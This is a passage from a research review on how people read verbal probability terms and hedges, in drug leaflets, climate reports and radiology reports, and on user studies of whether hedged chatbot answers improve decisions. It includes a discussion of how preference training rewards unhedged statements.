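| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% |

Individual estimates varied widely around the averages, from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common". Some people therefore gave "rare" side effects a higher probability than others gave "common" ones.

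Choosing different words may not prevent misunderstanding. In *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets*, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) asked 1,003 adults in England to estimate how many of 10,000 people would get a side effect described in various terms. For mild side effects, 81% took "common" to mean more than 1 in 10, and the results for "likely" and "high chance" were almost the same. They conclude that people sort all such terms into two groups, "likely" and "not likely".

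That conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers grouped the answers into the official bands, and the top band covers everything from just over 10% to 100%, so it would hide a difference between 30% and 90%. Andreadis and colleagues report different averages for "possible" (43%), "probable" (70%) and "very likely" (84%). Words seem able to convey a few broad levels in the middle and upper part of the scale, but they fail at the bottom, where most serious drug risks lie. In one study cited in a 2014 review by Büchter and others, people took even "almost never" to mean 9.9% on average.

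In the English survey, people also took every term to mean a lower risk when it described a seizure or difficulty breathing than when it described a headache or nausea. A check that used one fixed hedge for each level of confidence could therefore make a serious danger seem less likely than an equally likely minor one.

### Words against numbers

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), the most careful review comparing the two formats, combined ten randomized trials in which people read short leaflets that differed only in how they gave the frequency of a side effect. On average, readers' estimates were 35 percentage points higher with words than with numbers for "common" side effects, and 10 points higher for "rare" ones.

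On a six-point scale, readers who saw numbers also rated themselves 0.9 points more likely to take a medicine with a common side effect and were about half a point more satisfied with the information. These effects are small to moderate, and most participants were imagining an illness and answered immediately after reading.

Even among readers who saw the exact figure, only 9% to 50% gave the correct probability, depending on the trial. Some may have had trouble with numbers, but Büchter and colleagues suggest that others may have thought their own risk was above average. Someone who read "2.5%" and answered "8%" may therefore have understood the leaflet.

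*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of rules for medicine labels and leaflets, found in a literature search up to July 2026. Numerical formats generally improved comprehension, but no study directly showed fewer medication errors, adverse drug events, hospital stays or deaths.

One trial in their review shows that wording can affect how people feel. All the participants took a placebo. Among those who read the standard, negatively framed description of side effects, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a more positive version. Exaggerating a risk to be cautious can therefore cause harm.

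Vague words don't always make people more cautious, though. In a study described on the website of the University of North Carolina's pharmacy school, describing side effects without numbers made patients less willing to take a medicine, while describing benefits without numbers made them more willing. Sue Blalock, one of the researchers, said that leaving out numbers appeared to bias decisions "in opposite directions". If a chatbot says that a drug "may" prevent a stroke and "may" damage muscles, a reader could overestimate both effects.

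A number can also mislead if it lacks a baseline, and a check that only looks for a number would miss this. Büchter and colleagues describe a 1995 scare in Britain, when media reports and letters to doctors said that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was as small as 0.014%. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions.

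### "Very likely" in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also gives probability words fixed meanings and includes a table of them in its reports. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 people from a university community read sentences from an IPCC report and gave the lowest and highest probabilities that each sentence could mean. Without the IPCC's table of official probability ranges, only 6.1% of people's ranges for the four main terms fell entirely within the official ones. When people could open the table at any time, the figure rose only to 13.5%. This is a strict test, since most of the other ranges overlapped the official ones, but the table didn't override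 people's ordinary sense of the words.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than intended. Readings of "rare" also shift toward the middle. People will therefore tend to read a hedge meant to convey 95% as a lower probability, and one meant to convey 1% as a higher probability.

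Half of the survey respondents saw a numerical range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study, respondents' interpretations matched the official meaning 27% of the time without these numbers and 40% with them. The numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages, which would be useful for a chatbot that answers in many of them.

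Another option is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Budescu describes ranges based on how Americans used the same four terms in daily life. When the researchers applied these ranges to answers from Australia and Britain, about 40% matched, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Some of that gain was inevitable, because the new ranges for the extreme terms were wider and so easier to match. Still, a developer who wants a fixed list of hedges should base it on readers' estimates, as RALC's creators tried to do, rather than on a committee's definitions.

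### Does a number beside the word help?

Studies of medicines seem to disagree about combining words with numbers, mostly because they compare the combination with different things. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020) compared it with words alone by asking 141 Dutch people who had had cancer to imagine considering chemotherapy. On average, those who read that a side effect was "common" put their own risk at 67.5%. Those who read "common" with "10 out of 100" beside it put it at 33.6%, which was much closer to the stated figure but still over three times as high.

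Personal wording made the word-only version worse. When the text said that a side effect was common in people of the reader's own sex and age group with the same cancer, readers' average estimate of the risk rose from 64.8% to 70.1%. Personal wording made almost no difference when the text also gave the number. Chatbots often adapt answers to the user, so their answers may need numbers more than a printed leaflet does.

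Other trials compared the combination with a number alone and found that adding the word can make understanding worse. University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015) describes a trial of the combined format, which European regulators now recommend. Yang and colleagues report that the format raised the 339 participants' estimates for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel they were asked about, four of them significantly. Peter Knapp, who led the trial, cautioned that it was a single study of one medicine with participants recruited online.

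By contrast, an earlier trial, *Perceived risk of tamoxifen side effects* (Knapp, Gardner and colleagues, 2010), found that people estimated the risk of one side effect, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), more accurately when they saw a word as well as a number. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* also found mixed results for adding words to numbers. There is therefore strong evidence that a number works better than a word alone, but only weak evidence that adding a word to a number helps.

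Patients' preferences are less clear. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words. When researchers offered numbers, words or both, 18% to 54% chose both. It is reasonable to keep the word for readers who dislike numbers, as long as the number stays beside it.

### Doctors reading other doctors

Webster and colleagues cite research in which physicians and pharmacists, despite their training, also overestimated the risks described by the European side-effect terms. Clear wording is especially important in radiology, because another doctor often chooses the treatment based on the radiologist's written description of a scan.

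*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) cites a 2023 survey that asked radiologists what phrases like "possibly" meant. For "possibly", 4.9% chose a probability of 5% or less, 17.6% chose 10% to 25%, 16.9% chose 25% to 75%, and 0.7% chose 75% to 90%. Because the radiologists who write reports interpret the word differently, a doctor who receives one can't tell from the word alone what probability the radiologist meant.

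The paper therefore represents each phrase as a spread of probabilities, much like the Beta distributions described earlier. This distinguishes "exactly equal probability" from "maybe", even though both might average about 50%.

"Cannot exclude pneumonia" is even harder to interpret. It is literally true whether the chance of pneumonia is 2% or 40%. Because a scan can rarely exclude anything completely, a radiologist could add the phrase to almost any report without being wrong, and the referring doctor would still have to decide whether to treat the patient.

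Researchers have tried to convert such language into numbers automatically. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) ranks hedged findings by how certain they sound, then uses an S-shaped curve to turn the rankings into probabilities. Two radiologists supplied the fixed points for the curve by scoring "less likely" and "most likely" from 0 to 100 in ten example sentences each. Two people are a weak basis for a scale, given how much the surveyed radiologists disagreed.

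The phrase "most likely" is also a problem because it often compares explanations. If a shadow on a scan has a 40% chance of being an infection and a 30% chance of being each of two other things, infection is the most likely explanation but is probably not the cause. If a chatbot writes "This is most likely a cold", the sentence could mean either that a cold is the best guess or that a cold is nearly certain. A check could prompt the model to specify which meaning applies.

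### How patients react when a doctor is unsure

Doctors seldom admit uncertainty in plain words. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes research in which trained actors posing as patients told doctors they were worried about "something serious". Of the kinds of response the researchers recorded, "I don't know" was the least common.

The doctors interviewed for *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* disagreed about how admitting uncertainty affects patients. Some thought it would worry patients and weaken their trust, while others thought it would reassure them and strengthen their trust. Some expected it to lead to unnecessary tests, while others expected it to help patients understand why they didn't need more. The paper notes that there is little direct research on patients that could settle these disagreements.

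How a doctor expresses doubt seems to matter a great deal. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a review of 19 articles, includes a 2018 experiment by Bhise and others in which participants read one of three versions of a consultation about a sick child. In one version, the doctor openly said they were not sure of the diagnosis. In another, the doctor listed several possible diagnoses, and in the third, the doctor named the most likely one. Participants who read the open admission rated the doctor as less competent, trusted them less and were less inclined to follow their advice.

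This result favors explaining a range of possibilities over saying only "I'm not sure", but the study was small and used an imaginary visit. It also measured approval of the doctor rather than understanding. A patient who hears only the most likely diagnosis may trust the doctor more because they don't realize the diagnosis is uncertain.

In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, people compared videos in which a doctor expressed more or less uncertainty. Some took words such as "likely" and "unlikely" as a sign of honesty, and one said that hearing the possible diagnoses explained would build trust. A few thought the doctor lacked confidence. One of them objected when the doctor offered to do a further test if the patient came back, so even a sensible plan can sound hesitant.

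These findings conflict partly because the studies concern different kinds of uncertainty. According to the paper on doctors' views, there is evidence that uncertainty about a patient's outlook or treatment options can lower satisfaction, but that doesn't show the effect of an uncertain diagnosis. The studies also differ in how the uncertainty is explained. "This is probably a virus, but a stiff neck would change my mind" gives the patient something to watch for, which "I don't know what this is" does not.

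Patient satisfaction is also a poor measure of how well doctors communicate uncertainty. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes patients whose cancer was diagnosed late. Their family doctors had often first given them a harmless explanation for their symptoms without discussing other possible causes. Such a patient could leave the first visit satisfied and see no reason to return when the symptoms continued.

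Safety-netting is a doctor's advice about what to watch for and when to come back. Some people who preferred the more uncertain video thought it would make patients more likely to follow this advice. But some who preferred the other video said they would also feel able to return, so clear instructions may work even when the doctor says little about uncertainty.

### Can a language model choose the right word?

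A check that rewrites answers may let a language model choose the uncertainty wording. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested nine models on this task. Each model received 100 simulated repeated predictions (0.08, 0.06, 0.12 and so on) of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. It chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

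The main score, which had a maximum of 1, measured whether stronger words went with higher numbers, with a penalty for never using some of the words. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the other models scored lower. The researchers also compared the models' choices with published meanings of the words. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, while most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the likelihood.

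No model scored above 0.40 on the second task, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the numbers were. Giving them the correct summary figures instead of the raw numbers didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

The low scores may partly reflect the test. For an event with a chance near 50%, the standard deviation of the simulated predictions ranged only from less than 2 to about 7 percentage points. Nobody has established which of those values should be called "highly uncertain", and using a moderate term for all of them isn't obviously wrong. When the researchers scored the models against the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Most of the models were also small, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

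The simplest solution for a developer is to choose the word with a lookup table instead of the model. The table can convert a given probability into the same word every time, and the model can then fit that word into the sentence. Readers will still interpret the word in different ways, so the number should go with it.

### What a check could require

The easiest rule to enforce is that a frequency word needs a number. If an answer calls a side effect "common" or "rare", a program can look for a figure such as "1 to 10 in 100 people" in the same sentence and compare it with the leaflet. It should also reject relative figures, such as "doubles the risk", unless the answer gives the starting risk. The answer can drop the frequency word if the number is clear without it.

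The rule suits facts about the world better than estimates of whether a model's answer is right. The figure in a leaflet usually comes from studies of patients, but a confidence score may come from ten repeated answers and be wrong by 20 percentage points. Printing "63% sure" would suggest more precision than the check has. A developer who wants to show such a score would be more honest to give a broad range that they have tested against known answers. The wording should also make clear what the number measures, because "a 30% chance" could refer to the side effect or to the model being wrong.

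When a doubt can't be usefully expressed as a number, the research on doctors suggests giving a reason and a next step. The reason can be the one the check recorded when it flagged the claim. The next step needs a condition, such as a symptom or a date. Otherwise, a model could satisfy the rule by adding "see a doctor" to every answer, and the models Reis tested already gave some form of that advice in 97% of their answers.

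The sentence about Friday might then become: "Most colds clear up within a week or two. I can't tell whether yours will be gone by Friday, because I don't know when it started. If you have trouble breathing, get medical help right away."

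## Do hedged AI answers lead to better decisions?

A certainty check is meant to produce appropriate reliance, in which users accept correct advice and reject or verify wrong advice. Many experiments on hedged AI answers instead measure outcomes such as trust, which can change without anyone making a better decision.

### Five outcomes that studies mix up

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that some eye drops "may" keep for three months after opening, when the limit is 28 days. Researchers could measure the effect of that hedge in five ways.

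| Outcome | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Trust | The user thinks less of the chatbot or wants to use it less |
| Agreement | The user plans to keep the drops for three months |
| Verification | The user reads the leaflet |
| Confidence | The user feels more or less sure about the answer |
| Decision accuracy | The user throws the drops away after 28 days |

Only the last outcome protects the user's eyes, and the other four can change while it stays the same. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways of hedging. In each case, people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a chatbot that is right on 50 of them.

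| | Right advice accepted (of 50) | Wrong advice accepted (of 50) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 45 | 35 | 80% | 60% |
| A hedge on every answer | 35 | 25 | 60% | 60% |
| Hedges mostly on wrong answers | 43 | 20 | 63% | 73% |

When every answer has a hedge, people reject 10 more wrong answers but also 10 more right ones, so their accuracy stays at 60%. Well-placed hedges raise accuracy to 73%, but a study that measured only agreement would find them slightly less effective than hedging every answer.

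Hedging every answer does more harm when the chatbot is more accurate. If it were right about 80 of the 100 questions and people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, hedging every answer would lower their accuracy from 78% to 66%. Researchers often make the AI wrong half the time so that they have enough errors to study, which makes hedging look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system.

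### "I'm not sure" and "It's unclear"

In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance and Trust*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers adapted these from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Four were right and four were wrong. Everyone could search the internet.

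One AI group saw no hedges. In the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they appeared on right and wrong answers alike.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
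| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Correct decisions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made a significant difference on all four measures compared with no hedges, while impersonal hedges made no significant difference on any. Randomly placed hedges could raise accuracy by nine points because the AI was wrong half the time and people accepted most of what it told them, so almost any extra caution was likely to help.

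First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" seem to have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw hedges decided correctly 33.0% of the time. The first-person group did so 52.0% of the time when the answer was hedged and 43.6% when it wasn't. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models. The impersonal group showed no such effect, deciding correctly on 32.8% of unhedged wrong answers.

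People without AI did best, but a more accurate AI could have reversed that. Seeing unhedged AI answers raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% when the AI was right and lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would have to be right about 75% of the time for its answers to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

A similar calculation shows when a hedge is worth adding. The table gives the share of correct decisions within each hedged group.

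| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

If a hedge lowers accuracy by *L* points on right answers and raises it by *G* points on wrong ones, it improves decisions overall only if:

share of hedged answers that are wrong > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

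For first-person hedges, *L* is 3.0 and *G* is 8.4, so at least 26% of the hedged answers would have to be wrong for hedging to break even. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is 43%. In the earlier example, 43% of the careful check's hedged claims were wrong, compared with 22% of the strict check's. The careful check would improve decisions with first-person wording and roughly break even with impersonal wording, while the strict check would make decisions worse with either. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they show that an overactive check could harm the people it is meant to protect.

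Participants also inferred different causes of doubt from the two wordings. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, about 21% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A check that records why it flagged a claim could therefore reserve "I'm not sure" for gaps in the model's knowledge and "It's unclear" for disputed evidence. A few participants thought the hedges were there to avoid liability, which would give a reader no reason to doubt any particular answer.

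### When the hedges are perfectly placed

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested what people can do with nearly ideal hedges. Participants played a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI agent called Marvin. For each question, they could rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero.

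In the first experiment, 25 people saw only the beginnings of Marvin's answers. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the answer began with an expression of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", or with a plain statement, and about 10% of the time when it began with a hedge. This supports giving unhedged claims a high decisiveness score, because readers take plain statements as confident.

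The researchers then recruited three new groups of 25 people, who saw complete answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. For one group, Marvin always sounded certain when right and unsure when wrong. These participants made the right choice in 97% of rounds, and after about 20 rounds they followed the wording almost perfectly.

For the other two groups, Marvin's wording was misleading in five of the first 20 rounds and accurate in the remaining 30.

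| Marvin's early mistakes | Right choices, rounds 1–20 | Right choices, rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded certain when wrong | 76% | 86% |
| Sounded unsure when right | 66% | 98% |

Someone who always followed the wording would have made the right choice in 75% of the first 20 rounds. Unnecessary hedges did more damage at first, but people recovered from them completely. After confident errors, people were still doing worse in the later rounds. They also began to rely on more of the hedged answers (9%, compared with 3% in the first experiment), even though all of those answers were wrong. This is a reason to weight missed errors more heavily than false alarms in a check, at least for new users.

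The 97% is a ceiling on what to expect in practice, because the researchers used the known answers to place the hedges. That is equivalent to having a confidence signal with an AUROC of 1, while real signals mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably raised the average.

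### The same hedge in different settings

A hedge's effect also depends on its context. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar game in three experiments with 50 people each. Participants saw openings such as "I'm pretty sure it's" but not the answers, so the results show how people react to wording but not whether they decide well.

In one experiment, each person played with two agents that used the same moderately confident phrases. Otherwise, one agent sounded certain and the other unsure. People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the unsure agent, and the difference reached 20% for "I'm pretty sure it's". A phrase seems to sound stronger when the speaker is usually more doubtful. If a check adds hedges to much of what a chatbot writes, readers may therefore treat its milder hedges as assurances.

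People also relied on moderate phrases more often for college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%). The researchers suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation. Adding greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of an agent's answers made it seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than two percentage points on average.

These effects are modest compared with the difference between hedging and sounding certain, but large enough to affect a check that maps each confidence level to a fixed phrase. Developers should test the phrases in the product, with its usual tone and subjects, as well as in isolated sentences.

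### What raters prefer

In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people's decisions more accurate but made people less willing to use the AI. Companies train chatbots on which answers people prefer, so training rewards answers that raters like, even when other answers would help them make better decisions.

The capital-city study looked for this bias in four training datasets of preferred and rejected answers. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters preferred plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

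These differences are small, but a reward model trained on the same collections strongly favored plain statements. It gave answers about capital cities an average score of 4.03 when they were plain, 0.82 when they expressed certainty and −1.86 when they contained a hedge. Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT and Llama 2 models used more hedges than expressions of certainty before training on human feedback, and the reverse afterward. These models date from 2023, but reward models Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 had a similar bias.

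Readers treat plain statements as confident, so they may prefer an answer that leaves out a doubt they needed to see. A developer who compares two versions of a chatbot by asking users which they prefer could therefore remove hedges that were helping.

### Recognizing a doubtful answer isn't enough

Even when people can tell from the wording which answers to doubt, they may not know what to do instead. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's accuracy from its explanations. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

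With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. The probabilities the models had assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the wording of the explanations did not convey.

The researchers then produced versions of each explanation that said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A rewriting model that adds explanation to a hedge may therefore cancel some of the hedge's effect.

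Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. For example, they kept a rating of a "not sure" explanation if the model's confidence in that answer was low. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, though, since no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence.

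Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also gave their own final answers, and matched wording did not make those answers more accurate. People mostly knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

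The format of the questions helps explain why the medical study found a benefit and this one didn't. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, while someone who rejects option C still has to choose among A, B and D. The medical participants could also search the internet, while these participants had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation. Most real questions are more like the multiple-choice ones, or harder. Learning that "three months" is doubtful doesn't tell the user with the eye drops that the limit is 28 days, so the warning is most useful when they can check the leaflet.

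### A general disclaimer against marks on specific words

One experiment found that a general disclaimer was more useful than a claim-specific hedge. In theory the hedge should be more useful, because a disclaimer that appears on every answer can't help a reader tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

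A control group saw ordinary advice, and three other groups saw modified versions:

- **Disclaimer.** Every piece of advice ended with a reminder that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem."
- **Highlighting.** Red or pink marked words to which the model had given a low probability, below about 37% for red and 61% for pink.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice gave the reasoning but left participants to work out the conclusion.

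The researchers looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. They divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which people followed bad advice, so a higher ratio means more appropriate reliance. On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly. Highlighting and implicit answers made people reject more bad advice, but also seemed to make them reject more good advice. On the jars, none of the three improved the ratio.

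The ratio can improve without better decisions, so this is weaker support for disclaimers than it seems. In the invented example at the start of this section, hedging every answer raises the ratio from 1.29 to 1.40 while accuracy stays at 60%. The LSAT scoring also counted switching from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, although this doesn't change the number of correct answers. None of the interventions changed accuracy significantly on either task. Across all four groups, LSAT accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after the advice, well short of the 62.1% people would have reached by choosing the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

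The highlighting was also a poor example of a claim-specific hedge. A word's probability reflects the model's choice of wording as well as its knowledge, so the red marks could fall on a harmless phrase. Participants learned that the colors meant uncertainty but not how the researchers had calculated it.

The reminder to verify may have helped on the LSAT questions because people could reread the argument. They had no comparable way to check the number of beans in a jar. Each person saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that its effect might not last.

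### Stronger warnings about AI in general

If a short disclaimer has little effect, a company could explain the risks in more detail. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 adults in the United States in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. A baseline group of 116 saw only the usual disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes", below example conversations about health. The other 384 first read cards describing risks of language models, each with an example. Some cards covered general risks and others risks specific to health. Some people also read about how the models work and why the risks arise.

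The cards reduced trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a small-to-medium effect, and the health-specific cards reduced it more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work made no significant difference. People's confidence in deciding when to rely on AI stayed about the same, at 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them.

Among people who scored higher on a short test of AI knowledge, those who read the cards were more confident about when to rely on AI than those who didn't. People who scored lower lost more trust but gained no such confidence. The cards also made people less inclined to choose AI over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a health condition. They had no significant effect on preferences for emotional companionship, where people still favored AI.

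None of this shows whether the cards improved decisions, because participants never had to accept or reject an answer. People's confidence in their own judgment is a poor measure of its accuracy. In the baseline group, the people who understood language models least were among the most confident about when to rely on them, so lower confidence might have been more appropriate for these people.

The cards may have corrected an inflated view of AI, especially among people who knew little about it. A general warning like this can help people decide which tasks to bring to a chatbot, and a well-placed hedge can help them with a particular answer.

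### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A check that finds a doubtful claim has to decide how precisely to point to it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail. They gave 192 people, in four groups of 48, eight yes-or-no medical questions with answers from a version of GPT-4o that was right half the time. Participants could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, and each of the others saw one of three displays:

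- a single bar with the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- shading on individual words, with darker red for words the model had given a lower probability

| | No display | Whole answer | Arguments | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Questions on which people clicked a link | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8% | No significant change |
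| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Correct decisions | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed the accuracy of people's decisions. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 82.7% to 88.6% when it was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong, so the gains and losses almost canceled out. People may have agreed more because the unshaded words looked like claims the system had approved. Hedging everything has the opposite effect, making people reject right and wrong answers alike.

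The diagram reduced link clicks and web searches without increasing agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used it to verify answers instead of checking outside sources. This could be sensible if the scores were accurate, but the same model produced the diagram and the answer, so the diagram could easily repeat the model's mistakes. People with the diagram also felt less sure of their own answers than people with no display, so a developer who looked only at confidence would think the diagram had made them more careful.

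The researchers mostly left the model's uncertainty scores unchanged and didn't select questions on which the scores were accurate. The experiment is therefore more realistic than one with perfect hedges, but it can't show whether better scores would have helped. Some participants noticed that the scores were sometimes wrong, including one who wrote that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers".

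The difficulty of the questions may also have limited accuracy. One participant reported checking everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. A hedge can prompt people to look for evidence, but they may not find or understand it.

### Telling people what to check

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make checking easier. It lists the passages in a long answer that are most likely to be wrong, in order of priority. For each one, it explains the concern and suggests a next step, such as searching for a source or asking a follow-up question. A small statistical model scores the passages using signals from the language model as it writes. The researchers trained this small model on 7,059 passages that another model had labeled using web searches.

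Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed two long answers about people, events or scientific topics before handing them to an imaginary teammate. They used U-Lens for one answer. For the other, they saw labels from the same scoring model that rated each sentence's support as low, medium or high. They could check only five passages per answer.

| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
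| Checks spent on passages with no error (of 5) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgments about the checked passages | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the final note (0 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

People wasted far fewer checks with U-Lens, finished sooner and found the work less demanding. Their judgments about the passages were not significantly more accurate, but with only 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a real gain of 10 points.

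The result is encouraging because U-Lens used a working confidence signal instead of known answers. But the researchers generated the answers with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and excluded those that were nearly flawless or full of errors. With a more accurate chatbot, a larger share of the listed passages would be sound, because flags become less reliable as errors become rarer. U-Lens also differed from the sentence labels in several ways at once, so the study can't show whether the ranking, the explanations or the suggested steps made the difference.

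### When hedges go with better decisions

Six of these eight studies measured the accuracy of people's decisions or judgments. The table shows how the hedges or marks in these studies related to the AI's actual errors.

| Study | Basis for the hedges or marks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Chance | 72.8% with first-person hedges, 63.9% with none |
| Zhou and colleagues, capital cities | Known answers | 97% with perfect hedges, lower with misleading ones |
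| Steyvers and colleagues | The model's own confidence, matched afterward | No improvement |
| Bo and colleagues | Word probabilities, or the same disclaimer on everything | No significant change |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Word probabilities or the model's stated confidence | No significant change |
| Mei and colleagues | A trained scoring model | 72.5% with U-Lens, 62.5% with labels, not significant |

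Only the capital-city study used known answers to place its hedges, and it produced by far the highest accuracy. Poelitz and colleagues likewise found, in the puzzle experiment described earlier, that people judged moves better when only the wrong ones had hedges. People can therefore make good use of well-placed hedges. But none of the eight studies tested whether people make better decisions when a working check rewords an AI's claims.

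Among hedges placed without knowing the correct answers, only those placed at random produced a significant gain, and that was with an AI that was wrong half the time. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time may not produce the same gain, because the extra caution would mostly affect good advice.

Across these experiments, hedges seem most likely to improve decisions when many of the hedged answers are wrong and readers can practically find a better one. The wording should make clear that the doubt is about this particular answer. Claims without a hedge need to be reliable, because readers take plain statements as confident. The hedge "I'm not sure how long these drops keep, but the leaflet should give a limit" is specific about the doubt and gives the reader somewhere to check. Whether a hedge like this appears on the answers that need it depends on the confidence signal.

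A developer can test whether hedges improve decisions by randomly dividing users into three groups. One sees no hedges, one sees the check's hedges, and one sees the same number of hedges placed at random. With the chatbot making errors at its normal rate, the developer measures how accurate users' decisions are, separately for right and wrong answers. If the check's hedges work no better than the random ones, any benefit comes from general caution rather than from the check's confidence estimates.

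## Do people stop noticing caveats that keep appearing?

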